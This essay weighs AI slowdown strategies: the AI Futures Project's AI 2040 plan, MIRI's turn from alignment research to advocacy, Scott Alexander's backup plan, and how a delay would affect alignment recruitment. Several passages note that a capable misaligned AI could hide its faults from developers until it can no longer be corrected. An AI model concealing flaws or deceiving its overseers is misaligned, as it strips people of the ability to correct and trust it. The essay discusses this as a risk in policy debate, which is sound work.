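The United States may have more time to slow down than its lead over China suggests. Daniel Kokotajlo argues in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing one would slow the other. That seems likely while Chinese companies can learn from American models, but nobody has tested how long the effect would last.

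### The case for a long slowdown

The AI Futures Project thinks the world needs much more time than a domestic slowdown could provide. When Lifland and colleagues published their forecast for 2027, they called it incredibly urgent to pause or substantially slow frontier development. In their view, no company is on track to align a SAR, and using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. They also expected China to be able to steal the method for training a SAR, and perhaps the model itself.

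Lifland wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China was determined to race, the companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei disagrees, calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks it would delay great benefits and let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He also thinks companies can build AI safely if they slow down enough to be careful.

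Much of this disagreement is about how long alignment will take. In his first essay on pacing, which Gould and Bostock quote, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

In *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation for how to use those years, whereas *AI 2027* was a forecast.

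Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, explained its four principles to Rodriguez. First, governments would forbid intelligence explosions so that AI improves steadily each year. Second, companies would publish how they train their models. Third, less advanced companies and countries would catch up so that nobody controls the only powerful systems. Fourth, governments would be able to undo the growth in computing power if the deal collapsed.

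The fourth principle answers the objection that chips would accumulate during the slowdown. If the deal then broke down, companies could resume the race with 10 or 100 times as much computing power and go much faster than before. Kokotajlo proposes destroying data centres built since the agreement. That may be the hardest part to carry out, because each government would have to give up its newest chips just when it most feared the other.

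Checking compliance may be easier. The plan estimates that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another, and that monitoring hardware would initially cost less than $10 billion.

The slowdown would still feel fast to most people. AI would reach the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s and stay there for a time, while the economy roughly doubled every year and only 8% of Americans still had paid work. The main aim is to keep AI from advancing much beyond that level until researchers know how to align it.

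Kokotajlo thinks solving alignment will take years because a capable, misaligned AI could hide its faults until people can no longer correct them, so developers can't rely on fixing problems as they appear. They may have to halt and restart training several times on the way to superintelligence. He doubts that human researchers could finish in a decade by themselves, but thinks a vast number of fast AI researchers could plausibly do it in a few years if people had already aligned them. He therefore wants to slow AI development and also use AI labour for alignment research.

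The plan's creators give something like it a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. One reader of the announcement questioned its assumption that political leaders will see AI as a race to superintelligence with China by 2028, and thought the American government might take over the AI companies, since many voters dislike them. Officials could find a nationalised project easier to slow down, but they could also speed it up.

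### From alignment research to advocacy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares is president, focused on technical alignment research until about 2022. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its priorities instead, partly because it thought the research needed more time.

MIRI (2024) said that it had become less hopeful about technical solutions, and that since the release of ChatGPT, politicians and the public had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than it expected. It now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. If that was politically impossible, it wanted governments to prepare the laws and technology they would need to shut down a dangerous project later.

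Soares and Yudkowsky believed that people should not try to align such systems until technology had made people smarter. If they are right, training thousands more alignment researchers would achieve little, even if AI development were delayed by ten years.

Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed with the change. She thought that research was MIRI's greater strength and that well-supported technical arguments would persuade officials and companies more than philosophical ones aimed at the public. One reader worried that policy would draw people away from new ideas. The reader guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to the whole problem, too few to show that it was hopeless, and pointed out that scientific breakthroughs often come suddenly.

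Another reader feared that MIRI would lose credibility if it stressed how hard alignment is and researchers then appeared to make progress. AI agents' success with measurable alignment problems in 2026 could damage MIRI's credibility in this way, although that success doesn't show that anyone can align a system far more capable than people.

Some evidence suggests that the advocacy has reached politicians. MIRI (2025) reported that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, had become a bestseller, and that members of Congress had called it valuable to their thinking. But this is MIRI's own account of what politicians think, and it doesn't show that they have acted on it. MIRI was also still looking for someone to measure which of its messages worked.

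In November 2026, MIRI launched an advertising campaign against superintelligence. rcc (2026) complained in *rcc's Shortform* that the advert neither defines superintelligence nor explains why it might kill people.

MIRI wrote in 2024 that its policy efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan it knew of looked even less likely to succeed. Someone more optimistic than MIRI about alignment could agree with its estimate of the policy efforts' chances and still prefer research.

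### Preparing for the race to continue

Scott Alexander thinks a global pause offers the best chance of survival but warns against relying on one alone. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a backup plan in case the race continues. Companies that take alignment seriously would try to stay ahead, then pause together for as long as their joint lead allowed. They would spend that time on alignment research, with help from AI systems just short of superintelligence, and would release a superintelligence only when a less careful rival was about to build one.

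This plan needs skilled alignment teams because the companies might have only two to six months to use. It also gives safety-minded staff a reason to stay at a company that is racing. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but can't think of a much better one if AI development isn't paused.

A month's delay late in AI development could produce far more research than a month's delay now, because the AI systems would be better. But a company would then have the most to lose by waiting, and its systems might already be good enough to deceive it. The early pause Lifland prefers would avoid these dangers but give researchers weaker systems to study and work with.

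Anthropic's pretraining delay hardly affects this choice. If the delay sets the company back by only two or three days of progress, it can still use almost all of its lead later.

A company that wants to use a lead over its competitors to work on safety also has to keep pace with them. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field but, like Karnofsky, thinks a leading company can get others to copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that even Anthropic's standards are far too low, so getting other companies to match them isn't worth encouraging those companies to race.

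### Whether advocacy takes researchers away

Advocacy and alignment research compete for some people but mostly need different kinds of people. In its 2025 appeal for donations, MIRI was looking for clear writers, public speakers and people with policy experience, along with independent researchers for its governance team. If a good machine learning engineer who is uncomfortable around politicians moved into advocacy, alignment research would probably lose more than advocacy would gain.

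Research and policy outreach compete more for senior people's time. Soares and Yudkowsky now work mainly on communications, and MIRI's chief executive, its governance researchers and Soares have given most of its briefings for officials. MIRI wanted to hire more people partly to free up time for its best speakers. A researcher doesn't have to choose between research and outreach if someone else can explain the findings to legislators.

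MIRI's advocacy uses little of the money available for AI safety. MIRI spent about $7.1 million in 2025, when specialist grantmakers distributed hundreds of millions of dollars a year. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026) reports that later gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves and made it more confident about hiring.

Some technical work helps both alignment research and efforts to slow AI development. The AI Futures Project's call for a pause relied heavily on METR's measurements, and a slowdown agreement would need engineers to build tools for checking how companies use their chips. Kokotajlo recommends that people who understand hardware work on these tools now. The tools would be useless to alignment researchers without an agreement, so building them is more of a gamble than most alignment research.

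### What a slowdown would mean for newcomers

A delay also makes recruitment more valuable, because newcomers have longer to use their training. If the field gains 250 people a year and powerful AI is a year away, recruits who take six months to become productive will contribute about 31 research-years before it arrives. Delaying AI by six months raises this to 125.

A long slowdown helps even more when recruits need longer training. Someone who needs two years to become useful will contribute nothing if powerful AI arrives in one year, but will contribute nine years of research if governments delay its arrival by another ten years. With a 10% chance of such a delay, which is within the range given for *AI 2040*, that person would contribute 0.9 years on average. Someone who needs only six months to become useful would contribute 0.5 years if there were no delay.

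If a ten-year slowdown happened and the field kept growing by 25% a year, recruits who took two years to start contributing would do nearly 60% of its research over the decade. The programmes that trained them would be among the most useful things the field had built. But if programmes close because their staff expect AI to arrive too soon for new recruits to help, the field could waste the first years of a slowdown rebuilding them.

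Students should be much more cautious about relying on a slowdown that hasn't happened yet. A chief executive's call for slower development, or a six-week delay at one company, changes very little for someone considering a five-year doctorate. An agreement between the United States and China with working inspections would be a good reason to start the degree.
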